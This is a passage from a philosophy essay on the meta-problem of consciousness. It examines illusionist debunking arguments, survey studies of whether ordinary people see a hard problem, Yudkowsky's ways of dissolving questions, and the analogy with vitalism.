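The requirement about reasons excludes trivial successes, such as a tape recorder that plays the sentence "I can't explain the redness of red" without having tried to explain it. Shlegeris's small program partly meets the requirement, though nobody has shown that its inability to name its colours has the same cause as ours. In 2018, Chalmers knew of no other program of this kind. The commenter said Yudkowsky had a long list of the components a full system would need, but did not give the list. Another reader wondered why anyone with a new and working theory of consciousness would not write it up.

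The commenter expected that anyone who met the standard would see what was right in our ordinary idea of experience, much as physicists kept the word "heat" while changing their idea of what heat was. The watch is a poor guide here because people only wanted to explain how its hands move, whereas a critic who understood every part of the talking system could still ask whether a pinch would hurt it.

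Language models already produce sentences about their own feelings. In 1987 Chalmers argued that almost any intelligent machine would say that it was conscious and would find this puzzling. Language models are a poor test of that prediction, because they learn from vast amounts of human writing, including descriptions of pain and philosophers' discussions of zombies. If a model produces the sentence "I can't describe what red is like for me", the reason may just be that people write such sentences. That does not show that the model feels nothing, but it means that to explain the model's words fully we still need to know why people began to say such things. A system that began to talk this way without ever having met human talk about feeling would be more informative. Even then Chalmers would be cautious, because Shlegeris's program already produces reports a little like ours, and most people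 would say that it is far too simple to be conscious.

### The debunking argument

Suppose that neuroscientists one day find a complete explanation of why we believe that we have feelings. An illusionist could then argue in the way that some atheists argue about God. The atheist explains why people believe in gods, perhaps by their fear of death, and points out that they would have believed in them even if there were none. Chalmers states the corresponding argument about feeling, though he does not accept it. With its reasoning spelled out, it runs as follows:

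1. Our beliefs about feeling have a full explanation that is independent of feeling.
2. If so, and if these beliefs are true, they are true only by luck.
3. Beliefs that are true only by luck are not justified.
4. So our beliefs about feeling are not justified.

This shows only that we have no good reason to believe in feelings, not that there are none. Chalmers also gives a bolder version, which concludes that intuitions with such an explanation are incorrect because it would be too great a coincidence if they were correct.

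The argument is strongest against epiphenomenalists. On their view, your pain plays no part in making you say "that hurt", so you would have said it without the pain. Yudkowsky, whom Chalmers quotes, mocks the idea of a physical Chalmers whose papers on consciousness "just happen to be perfectly right, by a separate and additional miracle". Epiphenomenalists can answer that laws of nature link pain to the brain processes that make us complain of it, so our complaints are reliably true. But it still seems lucky that the laws are like that, since under other laws the same processes might have come with pleasure, and we would still have complained of pain.

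Some illusionists argue that feeling is not real without waiting for neuroscientists to explain anything. They grant their critics that feeling, if it is real, cannot be reduced to anything physical. If it acts on matter, then physics is wrong about what moves the atoms in your tongue when you speak. If it does not, it has no effect on your brain, and you could not know that you had it. Both options are hard to believe, so they conclude that feeling is not real. This is a good argument against dualists, but it depends on the premise granted at the start, which type-B materialists reject. They think that pain is a brain process, and brain processes can move tongues without any conflict with physics.

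Type-B materialists also have a good reply to the debunking argument, based on what "independent" means. A physicist could explain why you believe there is a table in front of you by describing particles and light, without using the word "table". Your belief would still be justified, because some of those particles make up the table. Similarly, an explanation of why someone says "that hurt" could describe the pain without mentioning pain, if one of the brain processes it describes *is* the pain. A solution to the meta-problem guarantees only that the explanation does not mention feeling. To debunk our beliefs, the illusionist needs to show that feeling plays no part in the events the explanation describes.

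Materialists who tie pain to a particular kind of living tissue face a complication. Suppose that pain is the firing of C-fibres, and that a machine with silicon parts goes through the same steps as your brain and says "that hurt", just as you do, without being in pain. The steps you share with the machine seem to explain both remarks, and C-fibres are not among the things you share. The materialist can reply that C-fibres still help cause your remark, just as a spring can move the hands of one clock even though a battery moves those of another.

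Dualists can borrow this reply if they think feelings act on matter. On the view Chalmers finds most promising, feelings carry out the processes that make us talk about feeling, much as neurons carry out computations. It would still be partly luck that we have the feelings we talk about, since something without feeling might have carried out the same processes. He mentions one way to remove this luck, based on the philosopher Hedda Hassel Mørch's idea that the power to cause certain behaviour is part of a feeling's nature. If nothing but pain could play pain's role, it would be no accident that people who complain of pain are in pain.

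Chalmers has two further replies, which can persuade only people who already believe in feeling. One is that a belief about pain partly consists of the pain itself, so explaining the words "that hurt" does not fully explain the belief they express. The other is that your direct acquaintance with the pain justifies the belief, whatever caused the belief. Both may be true. But an illusionist denies that pain in this sense exists, so neither reply gives her a reason to drop the argument.

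### Can the explanation leave feeling out?

Balog, in *Disillusioned*, denies that anyone could fully explain our puzzlement without mentioning feeling or something closely related to it. She describes someone who likes all carnations except bright red ones and who, when offered one, says "I don't want this carnation in my house". The remark does not mention red, but an explanation of it must, or it will wrongly predict that he would refuse a pink carnation too. She argues that an explanation of why pain puzzles us must likewise include whatever is special about pain, or it will predict that we are puzzled by things that do not puzzle us.

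Balog imagines yogis who can recognise some of their own brain states directly, although being in these states does not feel like anything. The yogis have no idea what the states are physically, just as most people have no idea what happens in their brains when they are in pain. So they seem to meet every condition in Chalmers's sketch of a solution, leaving aside the parts about perception. But according to Balog, they would see no hard problem. She concludes that our pains must be present to us in a special way that nobody can describe without bringing in feeling.

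The examples prove less than that. A physicist could use the wavelengths of light that carnations reflect to explain which ones the man refuses, without using the word "red". Balog is a materialist and does not think that anything non-physical causes what people say. So if pains puzzle us but the yogis' states do not puzzle them, something in their brains must work differently, and an illusionist can cite this difference as her explanation. The yogis do show that Chalmers's sketch leaves something out.

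Balog accepts that a neural description of the brain could in principle explain our remarks. She thinks this would differ from the project Chalmers proposes, because it would explain brain events rather than judgments as we ordinarily describe them. On her view, if we describe our beliefs about feeling in everyday terms, their explanation has to mention feeling. If we describe them as brain events, it does not have to, but the beliefs can still be justified, because feeling may be among those events. Her reply in the second case repeats the point about tables and is enough by itself to block the debunking argument.

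### Evidence that fits every position

White (2021), in *The Hard Problem Isn’t Getting Any Easier*, doubts that explaining our talk will tell us who is right about feeling. Suppose someone says "I can't see how pain could be physical". A dualist can say that a non-physical pain helped make her say it. A type-B materialist can say that a brain process made her say it, that this process was her pain, and that the special way we think about our pains makes them seem non-physical. An illusionist can say that the process occurred but that she had no pain of the kind she conceives of. White argues that we cannot tell which explanation is correct unless we have already decided what pain is.

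He also uses this point against the debunking argument. A pavement can be wet from rain or from street cleaning. Street cleaning would explain the wet pavement, but that does not show that it did not rain, only that we cannot tell from the wet pavement whether it did. Likewise, a brain without feelings could produce our remarks, but that does not show that our brains produce them without feelings.

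Illusionists can reply that the two explanations are not on a par, because all sides agree that some brain mechanism is behind our remarks. If everyone knew that the street cleaners had just been, the wet pavement would no longer be a reason to believe it had rained. White answers that we have other reasons to believe in feeling, including what we find when we look inward and the lack of any agreed physical account of it. These do not help him much. The illusionists' mechanism is supposed to explain what we seem to find when we look inward, and if there is no feeling, it is not surprising that nobody has agreed on a physical account of it. But the illusionists' reply counts only against people who think that feeling is something added to the mechanism, as dualists do, and not against materialists who think that pain is part of the mechanism.

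White's conclusion is about the choice between these three broad positions. Research on why people talk as they do could still count against particular theories, as Chalmers thinks it may count against integrated information theory. It could also make it more or less plausible that pain is a brain state. If researchers find that one definite brain state sets off our complaints of pain and varies closely with how much we say it hurts, then the word "pain" has something in the brain to refer to. If they find that quite different states set off the same complaint on different occasions, with nothing else in common, illusionism becomes more attractive.

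Even if there is such a state, an illusionist may say it is not a feeling and only causes us to believe in one. Chalmers observes that the disagreement is then partly about words. The illusionist and the type-B materialist can agree that the state exists, that some mechanism makes us judge it to have a simple, inexplicable quality, and that it has no such quality. They disagree about whether to call the state a feeling. Chalmers thinks illusionists should not call it one, because our concept of feeling is a concept of the simple quality. But as Schwitzgebel's example of the Earth suggests, someone who says "that hurt" may be wrong about the nature of the state that made her say it and still be talking about that state.

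Even after scientists had explained in full neural detail why Chalmers asks why being in a given state feels like anything, he would still ask it. Their explanation would not show that his question has no answer, just as explaining why he asks what time it is would not show that that question has none.

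## Whether people outside philosophy see a hard problem

Chalmers writes as if anyone who thought about pain for a few minutes would ask his question. In 1997 he said that most people think something beyond functions needs explaining, and cited informal surveys in which a large majority agreed, "even at Tufts", the university where Dennett taught. By his account, Dennett conceded when faced with such a survey that there was at least an initial case for a further problem. Chalmers concluded from this that people who deny the hard problem carry the burden of proof.

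He gave no details of these surveys. If he polled audiences at philosophy lectures, they may have only just learned to see the problem. Eighteenth-century chemists were puzzled that metals gain weight when they burn only because they had learned that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston. A deflationist can suggest that the hard problem also arises only because of a theory, in which case the philosophers who teach that theory should have to justify it.

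Illusionists can't comfortably say that most people never get the impression that experience has a feel, because that would leave them less to explain. They want to explain why everyone gets this impression, and Kammerer does so by appealing to a theory of mind that we are born with. Irvine thought philosophers should take seriously the possibility that some people have no such intuitions, and argued that this fits badly with current explanations of why we have them.

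### Corporations and robots

Philosophers who believe in phenomenal consciousness group seeing red, feeling pain and feeling afraid together because each feels like something. Sytsma (2018) argues in *Experiencers and the Ambiguity Objection* that if this shared feature is as obvious as they say, people without philosophical training should group these states in roughly the same way.

Some early experiments seemed to show that people outside philosophy distinguish feelings from other mental states. Reuter's *Experimental Philosophy of Consciousness* describes a 2008 study in which Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz asked people how natural various sentences about companies sounded, from 1 ("sounds weird") to 7 ("sounds natural"). "Acme Corporation regrets its recent decision" scored 6.1 on average, but "Acme Corporation feels regret" scored only 2.8. Knobe and Prinz concluded that people must already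 make this distinction, because they will credit a company with decisions and attitudes but not with feelings.

The two sentences also differ in that only the first specifies what the regret is about. Adam Arico separated the two differences in 2010 with sentences such as "McDonald's is feeling upset about the court's ruling". Including "feeling" made no difference to how natural the sentences sounded, but including "about the court's ruling" made a large one. Sytsma and Machery objected more generally that someone might deny that companies have feelings just because companies do not behave like people, without having any idea of a felt side to mental states. Bryce Huebner and colleagues replicated the original result and found large differences between cultures. However, Wyrwa (2022), in *Does the Folk Concept of Phenomenal Consciousness Exist?*, says that the result has not held up in more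 rigorous designs.

In 2010 Sytsma and Machery described a simple robot called Jimmy, which either told colours apart or avoided something that would hurt a person, and asked people whether it saw red or felt pain. On a scale from 1 ("clearly no") to 7 ("clearly yes"), people without philosophical training gave average ratings of 5.15 for seeing red and 2.54 for feeling pain. People with philosophical training gave an average of 3.48 for seeing red, and most of them also denied that Jimmy felt pain. Sytsma and Machery inferred that ordinary people do not think of seeing red and feeling pain as the same kind of state. They first suggested that people care about whether a state is pleasant or unpleasant, but Sytsma abandoned this explanation after further experiments.

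The obvious objection is that "see" can also mean "detect", so people may have meant only that Jimmy detected red, as a supermarket scanner detects a barcode. Chalmers points out that he predicted this in 1996, when he wrote that "see" is more likely than "pain" to make people think of a function. To address this ambiguity, Sytsma and Eyuphan Ozdemir asked whether Jimmy *experienced* red, and the average answer was about the same as before. In *No Problem* (2019), they also extended the robot study to more than one culture and argued that the evidence already casts doubt on whether most people have a concept of phenomenal consciousness.

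Other evidence suggests that people outside philosophy do see a hard problem. Reuter reports three studies in which people grouped dreaming and vivid imagining more closely with pain than they had grouped seeing with pain. Someone who dreams of a red barn is not detecting anything red. So people may recognise that seeing has a felt side once a question turns their attention away from the thing seen.

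### Is pain just brain activity?

The robot studies are about which things have feelings, while *Do people think consciousness poses a hard problem?* (Díaz, 2021) asked more directly whether feelings are hard to explain. Participants, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks, read that every pain comes with activity in one region of the brain, and that the pain throbs if the activity is towards the back of this region and stabs if it is towards the front. They then said how far they agreed that this activity "fully explained" the properties of pain, and that the feeling of pain "is just" this activity.

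| What people read about pain | People | Agreed that brain activity fully explains it | Agreed that it is just brain activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The findings about the brain | 58 | 81% | 79% |
| The findings, some of them, or nothing | 64 | 81% | 77% |
| The findings, and that the question is controversial | 60 | 47% | 57% |

The same people answered matching questions about water and H2O in the first two studies. They accepted the explanations of pain and water equally readily in the first study, and the explanation of water somewhat more readily in the second. Reading about neuroscience did not cause them to accept the explanation of pain, since people who read nothing beforehand gave similar answers.

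In the third study, people also read that pain is subjective, that brain activity is objective, and that the relation between them had been debated for centuries. Agreement that pain is just brain activity then fell to about half. Díaz and two helpers sorted the reasons given by the 26 people who denied this. They classed 15 answers as claims that pain is something more and 15 as doubts about the science, with 4 in both groups. The three often disagreed about how to class an answer.

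In the fourth study, Díaz combined the answers of 119 people to four questions into one score. By this score, 41 per cent leaned towards seeing a problem, 48 per cent leaned against it, and the rest were in the middle. People who thought the science in the story was good and complete were less likely to see a problem. People's reflectiveness and the attention they paid to their own feelings made no clear difference. Díaz concluded that people who think they see a problem with consciousness really see a problem with the science.

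The figures support this conclusion less strongly than they appear to. Someone who doubts that brain scans could ever explain why pain hurts will probably also say that the science in the story is incomplete, so her puzzlement about pain may cause her doubts about the science. Díaz tried to rule this out by checking whether attention to one's feelings accounted for the link, and found that it didn't. But he measured this attention with statements such as "Being in touch with emotions is essential", which a person can agree with without ever having wondered why a pinch hurts.

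People also seem to have had trouble with the questions. On a scale from 1 to 7, they gave an average rating of 4.24 to the statement that brain activity fully explains the properties of pain, and 4.33 to the statement that brain activity cannot explain what it is like to feel pain. On average, then, they leaned very slightly towards both.

Gottlieb and Lombrozo (2017), in *Can Science Explain the Human Mind?*, asked people whether science could one day fully explain various things about the mind. People had more doubts about things that seem accessible only to the person who has them. In one of the six studies, though, only 7 per cent denied that science could one day fully explain headaches, and 8 per cent denied this for telling temperature by touch. WPSU, a radio station, lists pride and love at first sight among the things people thought harder for science to explain. Chalmers would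 draw the line elsewhere, since on his view the feel of a warm cup is as hard to explain as the feel of being in love. But people who agree that science could explain headaches may be thinking of why we *get* headaches, which is an easy problem.

### Zombies and duplicates

Fischer and Sytsma (2021), in *Zombie Intuitions*, tested whether ordinary people can conceive of zombies. Asking them directly did not work. When people rated whether a zombie story was conceivable and whether it was contradictory, over a third gave a neutral answer to at least one question, and another quarter gave inconsistent answers, such as that the story was both conceivable and contradictory.

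Fischer and Sytsma described scientists who scan a person and build an exact copy, molecule by molecule. The copy behaves just like the original, but "all is dark inside". Some participants read a version that called the copy a "zombie", and others read one that called it a "duplicate". They then rated statements about what the copy would be like. Of 638 people recruited through Google advertisements for a free personality test, 247 passed the attention and comprehension checks. Fischer and Sytsma based their estimate of how many could conceive of a zombie on the 188 who clearly accepted that the copy had the original's body and behaviour.

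Among these 188 people, 40 per cent of those who read "zombie" denied that the copy would have an inner mental life with feelings and emotions, compared with 20 per cent of those who read "duplicate". Two other questions about consciousness produced similar gaps. Fischer and Sytsma think that the word "zombie" brings to mind the lifeless zombies of films, and that people cannot fully ignore these even when the story rules them out. They conclude that most ordinary people cannot conceive of philosophical zombies, and that the argument from zombies against materialism therefore fails at its first step.

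In *Comments on Fischer and Sytsma (2021)*, Chalmers (2022) doubts that the word "zombie" matters much, because philosophers made the same argument for years with labels such as "absent qualia" and "imitation man", and it seemed to work about as well. Frankish (2022) is more sympathetic. He compares the philosophical zombie, which does everything a conscious brain does but lacks an essence of consciousness, to the film zombie, which does everything a living body does but seems to lack some essence of life. He suspects that the idea of a philosophical zombie is no better than that of a film zombie.

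The larger difficulty is that Fischer and Sytsma asked people what the copy *would* be like. Chalmers thinks that if scientists built such a copy, it would have feelings, because laws of nature connect feelings with processes in the brain. He claims only that we can coherently imagine a world without those laws, so someone who says that the copy would feel pain may agree with him completely. The story included the phrase "all was dark inside" to prevent this answer, but Fischer and Sytsma had found in an earlier test that the phrase can also suggest a mind full of bad thoughts and feelings. Some of their participants may therefore have pictured a gloomy copy rather than one without feelings.

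Fischer and Sytsma point to a study by Anthony Peressini that avoided the metaphor. He asked students whether there could be a person physically and behaviourally identical to them with no inner experience at all, and no more than 12 per cent thought so. This is strong evidence that students do not expect such people to exist, but weaker evidence about what they can imagine, since people often use "possible" to mean "could really happen".

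Experiments with imaginary copies have also produced some support for the other side. Bruce Hood and colleagues showed children aged six to eight a machine that seemed to duplicate a live hamster. All the children thought the original hamster knew their name, but about half did not think the copy did. When Matthias Forstmann and Pascal Burgmer described a perfect copy of a hamster to adults, they were less sure that the copy had the original's mental states, such as being afraid of a particular laboratory worker. The adults' average rating fell by 1.15 points on a seven-point scale, though it stayed above the midpoint. Reuter notes that this study combined fear with knowledge, so it does not show that people think feelings in particular are hard to copy.

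### Having the intuition without the vocabulary

People may be puzzled about why pain hurts and still not recognise that puzzle in a researcher's question about consciousness. Reuter found "hurt" 4,348 times and "itch" 43 times in a database of conversations with children and adolescents, but "conscious" only once, when a nine-year-old was reading a story about a sick rabbit. Researchers therefore cannot simply ask people whether consciousness is hard to explain. Wierzbicka (2019), in *From 'Consciousness' to 'I Think, I Feel, I Know'*, thinks that even philosophers should stop relying on words such as "consciousness" and "experience", which she says have no equivalents in many languages.

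Researchers also disagree about what people ordinarily mean by "pain". Reuter and Sytsma told people about soldiers who are badly injured but feel nothing until the battle is over. About 70 per cent said that during the battle such a soldier *has* pain but does not feel it. In another study, 65 per cent thought that a woman who suddenly seems to feel a pain in her ankle might be hallucinating it. Reuter and Sytsma infer that most people think of a pain as something in the body, like a bruise. Others reply that the word "pain" has several senses, or that the answers depend heavily on context. English and Korean speakers gave similar answers to questions about where pains are, but researchers disagree about whether one of these experiments can be translated into Mandarin.

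These answers are a problem for Kammerer's claim that we cannot make sense of an illusory pain. He could reply that the people in the study were thinking of something wrong with the ankle, and would find it much harder to suppose that the woman only seemed to be *feeling* anything. The same ambiguity affects Díaz's surveys. If people take "pain" to mean a condition of the body, it is not surprising that they think science can explain its properties. But Díaz got similar answers when he asked about "the feeling of pain", which partly answers this worry.

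Chalmers has another way to discount negative answers. Someone may deny that pain is more than brain activity because she trusts neuroscientists, although it still seems to her to be something more. Papineau says this is true of him. If every denial were explained this way, no survey could count against Chalmers, but he calls the wide spread of these intuitions an assumption that experiments could overturn. He also predicts that more people will find consciousness hard to explain than will call it non-physical. Díaz's third study fits this prediction, but his first two do not. In the third, 53 per cent denied that brain activity fully explains pain, and 43 per cent denied that pain is just brain activity.

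### Who has to prove what

Philosophers themselves are divided. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, which David Bourget and Chalmers ran, about 62 per cent of the philosophers who answered accepted or leaned towards the view that there is a hard problem, and about 30 per cent took the opposite view. In their earlier survey, 56 per cent favoured physicalism about the mind and 27 per cent rejected it. Many philosophers therefore probably accept both that there is a hard problem and that the mind is physical.

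Philosophers disagree about whether people outside philosophy see a hard problem. In Mind Chat's podcast *Is the 'Hard Problem of Consciousness' Nonsense Invented by Philosophers?*, Machery argues that academic philosophers invented the concept of phenomenal consciousness, and Michelle Liu disagrees. Chalmers says it is easy to get ordinary people to express puzzlement about how brain processes could explain consciousness. But according to SelfAwarePatterns' blog post *Regular people*, Frankish and Peter Carruthers say that students need persuading that there is a hard problem.

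Even if students learn to see the problem, it may be real, since a philosophy class might teach people to notice something about pain, much as practice helped Dennett's guitar listener hear the harmonic in an open string. Chalmers now makes a narrower claim than he did in 1997. In 2020, as Díaz quotes him, he said that most people have these intuitions, or at least most of the reflective people in Western cultures today. Díaz's fourth study is some evidence against this too, since people who did better on a test of reflection were no more likely to see a problem. But the test consisted of four trick questions, such as what place you are in if you overtake the runner in second place, and a good score doesn't show that someone has thought about pain.

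The surveys undermine Chalmers's original argument about the burden of proof. He cannot rely on most people agreeing that something beyond functions needs explaining when many people, asked about the feeling of pain, say that it is just brain activity. Dennett's side cannot claim the majority either, because the people who give that answer may agree with type-B materialists, who think that there is more to the concept of pain than functions. None of the surveys asked people to choose between that view and Dennett's.

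Better experiments could change minds on both sides. Researchers could explain to people in detail how a pinch makes the arm pull back, how the brain stores a memory of it and how the person comes to say "ouch", and then ask whether anything is left to explain. If many people in different cultures asked, without prompting, why it hurts, but asked nothing similar about memory, deflationists would struggle to call the problem an invention of philosophers. If hardly anyone asked why it hurts, Chalmers would have to defend the problem without appealing to common sense, and illusionists would have to explain why so few people show an illusion they hold to be universal.

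Researchers could also question students before and after their first course on the mind, and again a year later. If students came to see the problem in class and lost interest by the following year, that would support Machery. Chalmers would get more support if students said the class had put into words something they had wondered about as children, especially if researchers had recorded them wondering about it before the class.

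## Life, heat and light: when a question was rightly dropped

The question of why a pinch hurts might rest on a mistake even if everyone asked it. People once wondered what holds the Earth up. Nothing does, and astronomers can explain both why the Earth needs no support and why people thought it did, since everything they had handled fell when they let go. But people also drop good questions because they are tired of them or cannot see how to answer them. To judge whether deflationists are refusing the hard problem, we need a way to tell questions that rest on a mistake from good questions that people have merely given up on.

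### "Why do I think so?"

Yudkowsky proposed a method in several 2008 essays. In *Righting a Wrong Question*, he advises anyone stuck on "Why do I have free will?" to ask "Why do I think I have free will?" instead. The second question must have an answer, because the belief is a real event in a brain and something caused it. He suggests the same swap for "Why am I conscious?"

Asking why you believe something, instead of why it is so, works whether or not the original question is confused. You believe you are wearing socks because light reflects from the socks on your feet into your eyes, so the causes of your belief lead back to the socks. If you see a lake in the desert and it is a mirage, the causes lead back to hot air and bent light, and there is no lake among them. Yudkowsky would say that you have explained the lake away.

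He does not accept "I believe in free will because I have it" as an answer. Optics and physiology describe how socks affect eyes, and he wants a similar account of what in the brain detects free will and how.

Some readers tried the swap on consciousness and got stuck. One asked "Why do I think I'm experiencing something?" and could find no answer except that they really were experiencing something. Another suggested that the feeling of being conscious evolved because it makes an animal pay extra attention to itself. A third replied that this could be true of a creature without feelings, so the suggestion solved "everything but the Hard Problem".

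None of these readers traced the causes in as much detail as Yudkowsky asks for, so they did not show that his method fails. But the method may not settle the dispute even when it succeeds. If the causes of "that hurt" lead back to a definite brain state, an illusionist will compare that state to the hot air over the desert, and a type-B materialist will compare it to the socks.

### The tree in the forest

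Yudkowsky's example in *How An Algorithm Feels From Inside* is the old puzzle of whether a falling tree makes a sound if nobody hears it. One person says that it does, like any other falling tree, and another asks how there can be a sound that no one hears. One of them uses "sound" to mean vibrations in the air, and the other uses it to mean an experience of hearing. They agree that there are vibrations and that nobody has the experience. Yudkowsky wants to know why people go on arguing once they have all the facts.

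He imagines a factory where a worker sorts blue eggs, which she calls "bleggs", from red cubes. Most blue eggs contain vanadium, but about one in fifty contains palladium, as the cubes do. "Is it a blegg?" is a useful question while she is wondering which bin an egg belongs in or whether it will glow in the dark. Once she knows its colour, shape and contents, and whether it glows, she has nothing left to find out, but she may still feel that she doesn't know whether it is *really* a blegg.

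Yudkowsky traces this feeling to how a brain might store categories. Linking each feature of an egg to one central unit that stands for "blegg" takes far fewer connections than linking every feature directly to every other. But this unit can still be on or off after the worker has checked every feature, which feels to her like an unanswered question. The unit for "sound" has the same effect on people who argue about the tree. Yudkowsky adds that real brains are surely far more complex.

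A deflationist could adapt the idea by suggesting that your brain may have a central unit for "pain", linked to wincing, complaining, remembering and wanting the pain to stop. When a philosopher describes a zombie that does all these things, the unit could still be off, so it would seem to you that the zombie might not be in pain.

However, the puzzle about the tree goes away because "sound" splits into two questions with clear answers, and one of them is whether anyone had an experience of hearing. So the solution takes experience for granted, but the hard problem is about experience. To dissolve the hard problem in the same way, a deflationist would have to split "it hurts" into questions that have clear answers and are not about how anything feels. Dennett thought this was possible and Chalmers does not, but the tree example does not support either view.

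It also makes no difference to anyone whether the tree "really" made a sound. But if a drug will stop a patient from moving or crying out during an operation and then wipe her memory of it, she will still want to know whether the operation will hurt. A surgeon who told her that this was only a matter of words would not reassure her. A deflationist can say that she is worried about functions the drug leaves in place, such as distress and the wish for the operation to stop. That may be true, but then her question has an answer, unlike the question about the tree.

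### When to stop

In *Dissolving the Question*, Yudkowsky argues that you have dissolved a question when you can go step by step through how a brain produces it, find no step confusing, and no longer feel that there is a question. He writes that "a vague dissatisfaction should be as much warning as a shout". By this standard, it is not enough to prove that nobody has free will, or that the notion makes no sense, because people will go on thinking that they have it. Nor is it enough to suggest that hunter-gatherers who believed in free will were more cheerful and had more children, because this offers a reason why there might be an illusion without showing how a brain produces it.

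By this standard, nobody has dissolved the hard problem. Byrnes, for one, was still puzzled after working out an account based on Graziano's. Frankish expects the illusion to persist, as the Müller-Lyer illusion does. Those lines still look unequal after you measure them, but you stop wondering which is longer. Similarly, if illusionism is right, people who fully understand and accept it might still have the impression that a pinch has a feel, but they should stop wondering why it does. If they go on wondering, the explanation is probably missing something.

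A person can also stop wondering too soon. Yudkowsky warns that refuting a foolish belief is so satisfying that people may not notice how much they have left unexplained.

*Wrong Questions* treats a question as likely confused if you cannot imagine any state of the world that would answer it. Nobody will ever know what Elizabeth I was thinking when she woke up on her fortieth birthday, but the question is sound because it is easy to imagine possible answers. Yudkowsky cannot imagine what would answer "Why does anything exist at all?" and infers that he is confused. A reader of the essay thought the hard problem was also a wrong question, because rival camps have argued about it for so long without evidence that would persuade an impartial observer.

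Being unable to imagine an answer to a question is weak evidence at best that the question is confused. Patricia Churchland complained that believers in the hard problem argue from ignorance, because they cannot imagine how neurons could explain feeling and conclude that neurons cannot explain it. Someone who concludes that the question is confused because they cannot imagine an answer is also arguing from ignorance.

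### "What was it like?"

Wittgenstein hoped to free people from philosophical questions by reminding them how they ordinarily use the words. He used his story of the beetle in the box to challenge the idea that "pain" names a private object that each person finds inside. If the word worked like that, he argued, whatever was in the box would be irrelevant to the conversation. He wrote that pain itself is "not a something, but not a nothing either". He thought a child learns to say "it hurts" in place of crying, so the word is tied to crying and comforting from the start.

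P. M. S. Hacker, a philosopher known for his commentaries on Wittgenstein, took a similar approach to the phrase "what it is like". If you ask a friend what it was like to meet the Queen, you want to know what she made of it, and she may say "terrifying" or "rather dull". People would have no answer to that question about most of what they see and do. If you ask her what it was like to see the lamp-post on the corner, she will wonder what you mean. Hacker concluded that philosophers are wrong to say there is something it is like to have each conscious experience.

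This is a fair objection to defining consciousness by that phrase. It is weaker in the case of pain, because "What was it like to be pinched?" has an ordinary answer, "It hurt", and anyone can then ask why it hurt.

The way we learn a word does not limit what we can ask about what it names. Children learn the word "wind" from seeing trees bend and hats blow away, but they can still ask what makes the wind blow. A follower of Wittgenstein may reply that people can detect moving air without looking at trees or hats, whereas it is a confusion to look for pain apart from everything that people in pain do and say. But this reply assumes that there is nothing more to pain than what people in pain do and say, which is a conclusion Dennett thought he had to argue for.

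### What vitalists believed

Dennett preferred to argue from precedent. He imagined a vitalist, someone who thinks that living things need more than physics and chemistry, lecturing molecular biologists. The vitalist tells them that reproduction, growth, metabolism and self-repair are the easy problems of life, and that the really hard problem is life itself. He says we can imagine something that did all these things "but that wasn't, you know, alive". Dennett replied that the vitalist cannot imagine this. Chalmers agreed that the vitalist is making a conceptual mistake, and Dennett wanted him to show that people who ask about the hard problem are not making the same one.

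Chalmers replied that Dennett had to invent his vitalist because real vitalists asked how a mere physical system could reproduce or repair itself, not why reproduction and self-repair were accompanied by life. Biologists answered the vitalists' question by explaining how living things do what they do.

LaPorte (2008), in *Might Overcoming the Explanatory Gap Be Like Overcoming Vitalism?*, compares this with the historical record and finds that "vitalism" named a loose family of claims, which fared very differently from one another.

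| What some vitalists claimed | What happened to the claim |
|---|---|
| Only living tissue can make organic chemicals | Chemists made them without it |
| Physics and chemistry cannot fully direct an embryo's growth | Biologists rejected it |
| Living bodies depend on forces found nowhere else | Nobody found the forces |
| Consciousness belongs to an immaterial life spirit | Biologists ignore it, and some philosophers still defend it |
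| Biology cannot be reduced to physics and chemistry | Many biologists and philosophers still agree |

Experiments gradually refuted the claim about organic chemicals, and everyone involved knew what sort of result would count against their view. In 1828 the German chemist Friedrich Wöhler made urea, a substance found in urine, by heating ammonia with a compound called cyanate. The Swedish chemist Jöns Jakob Berzelius replied that urea must not be fully organic. Others worried that Wöhler had got his cyanate from an animal's horn. In 1845 Hermann Kolbe made acetic acid from purely inorganic materials, and vitalists retreated to narrower claims. Decades after Wöhler's experiment, Louis Pasteur was still arguing that fermentation needed living organisms, and he too was wrong.

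The question about forces was just as open to evidence. The chemist Justus Liebig thought of the vital force as a force of nature comparable to gravity. He wanted to know which forces were at work in a living body, and LaPorte points out that learning more about mechanisms can obviously answer that kind of question.

Some vitalists did ask a question like Chalmers's. L. R. Wheeler, who was still defending vitalism in 1939, used consciousness as one of his main arguments. But his question is the hard problem itself, so it can hardly serve as an example of a similar problem that science has solved.

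Searle, though a critic of Dennett, also drew hope from the history of vitalism. "We've been in this situation before in the history of science", he said in a lecture. He thought biochemistry had made it seem obvious that matter can be alive, and that neuroscience would do the same for feeling. LaPorte's history counts against Searle too, because it shows that biologists have not already succeeded at something similar. It leaves open whether neuroscientists will succeed.

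Garrett (2006), in *What the History of Vitalism Teaches Us About Consciousness*, argues against Chalmers that the comparison has merit and is a reason for scepticism. A defender can say that life now seems obviously a matter of functions only because biologists have explained so many of them, and that our grandchildren may find it just as obvious that pain is. They may, but this is a prediction about how people will think after feeling has been successfully explained, not evidence that it will be.

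### Heat, light and cuteness

Patricia Churchland used heat as her precedent, and her husband Paul Churchland used light. Both suggest that someone might once have insisted that physicists had explained everything about heat or light except heat or light itself.

Chalmers asks what someone could have thought was missing from the molecular explanation of heat. Physicists had to explain how heat expands metal, starts fires and passes from one thing to another, and they explained all of it by the motion of molecules. They did not explain why warmth feels as it does, but they could reasonably leave that for later. People who study consciousness cannot put it off, because the feeling of warmth is part of their subject.

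Paul Churchland imagined a nineteenth-century critic who used the arguments about consciousness against the physics of light. The critic complains that physics leaves out light's "visibility", and describes a blind Mary who knows all the physics but has never seen anything, and a universe physically identical to ours but dark. Chalmers points out that each of these arguments relies on the experience of seeing. The dark universe, for example, makes sense only if the same light travels through it but nobody sees anything.

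Dennett also made fun of Francis Crick, who had written that he had set aside "the redness of red" and hoped for the best. Dennett imagined a neuroscientist called Crock who says the same about perception, meaning the analysis and understanding of what the eyes take in. Real brain scientists once made a similar mistake by thinking that the eyes sent a picture to a screen in the brain, where the analysis could begin. In fact the analysis starts in the retina, so when they explained the early stages of vision they had already explained some of what they were putting off.

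This is a good warning to anyone who postpones explaining feeling until the end, since feeling may depend on the early stages too. But Crock postpones explaining a function, so he can explain it bit by bit.

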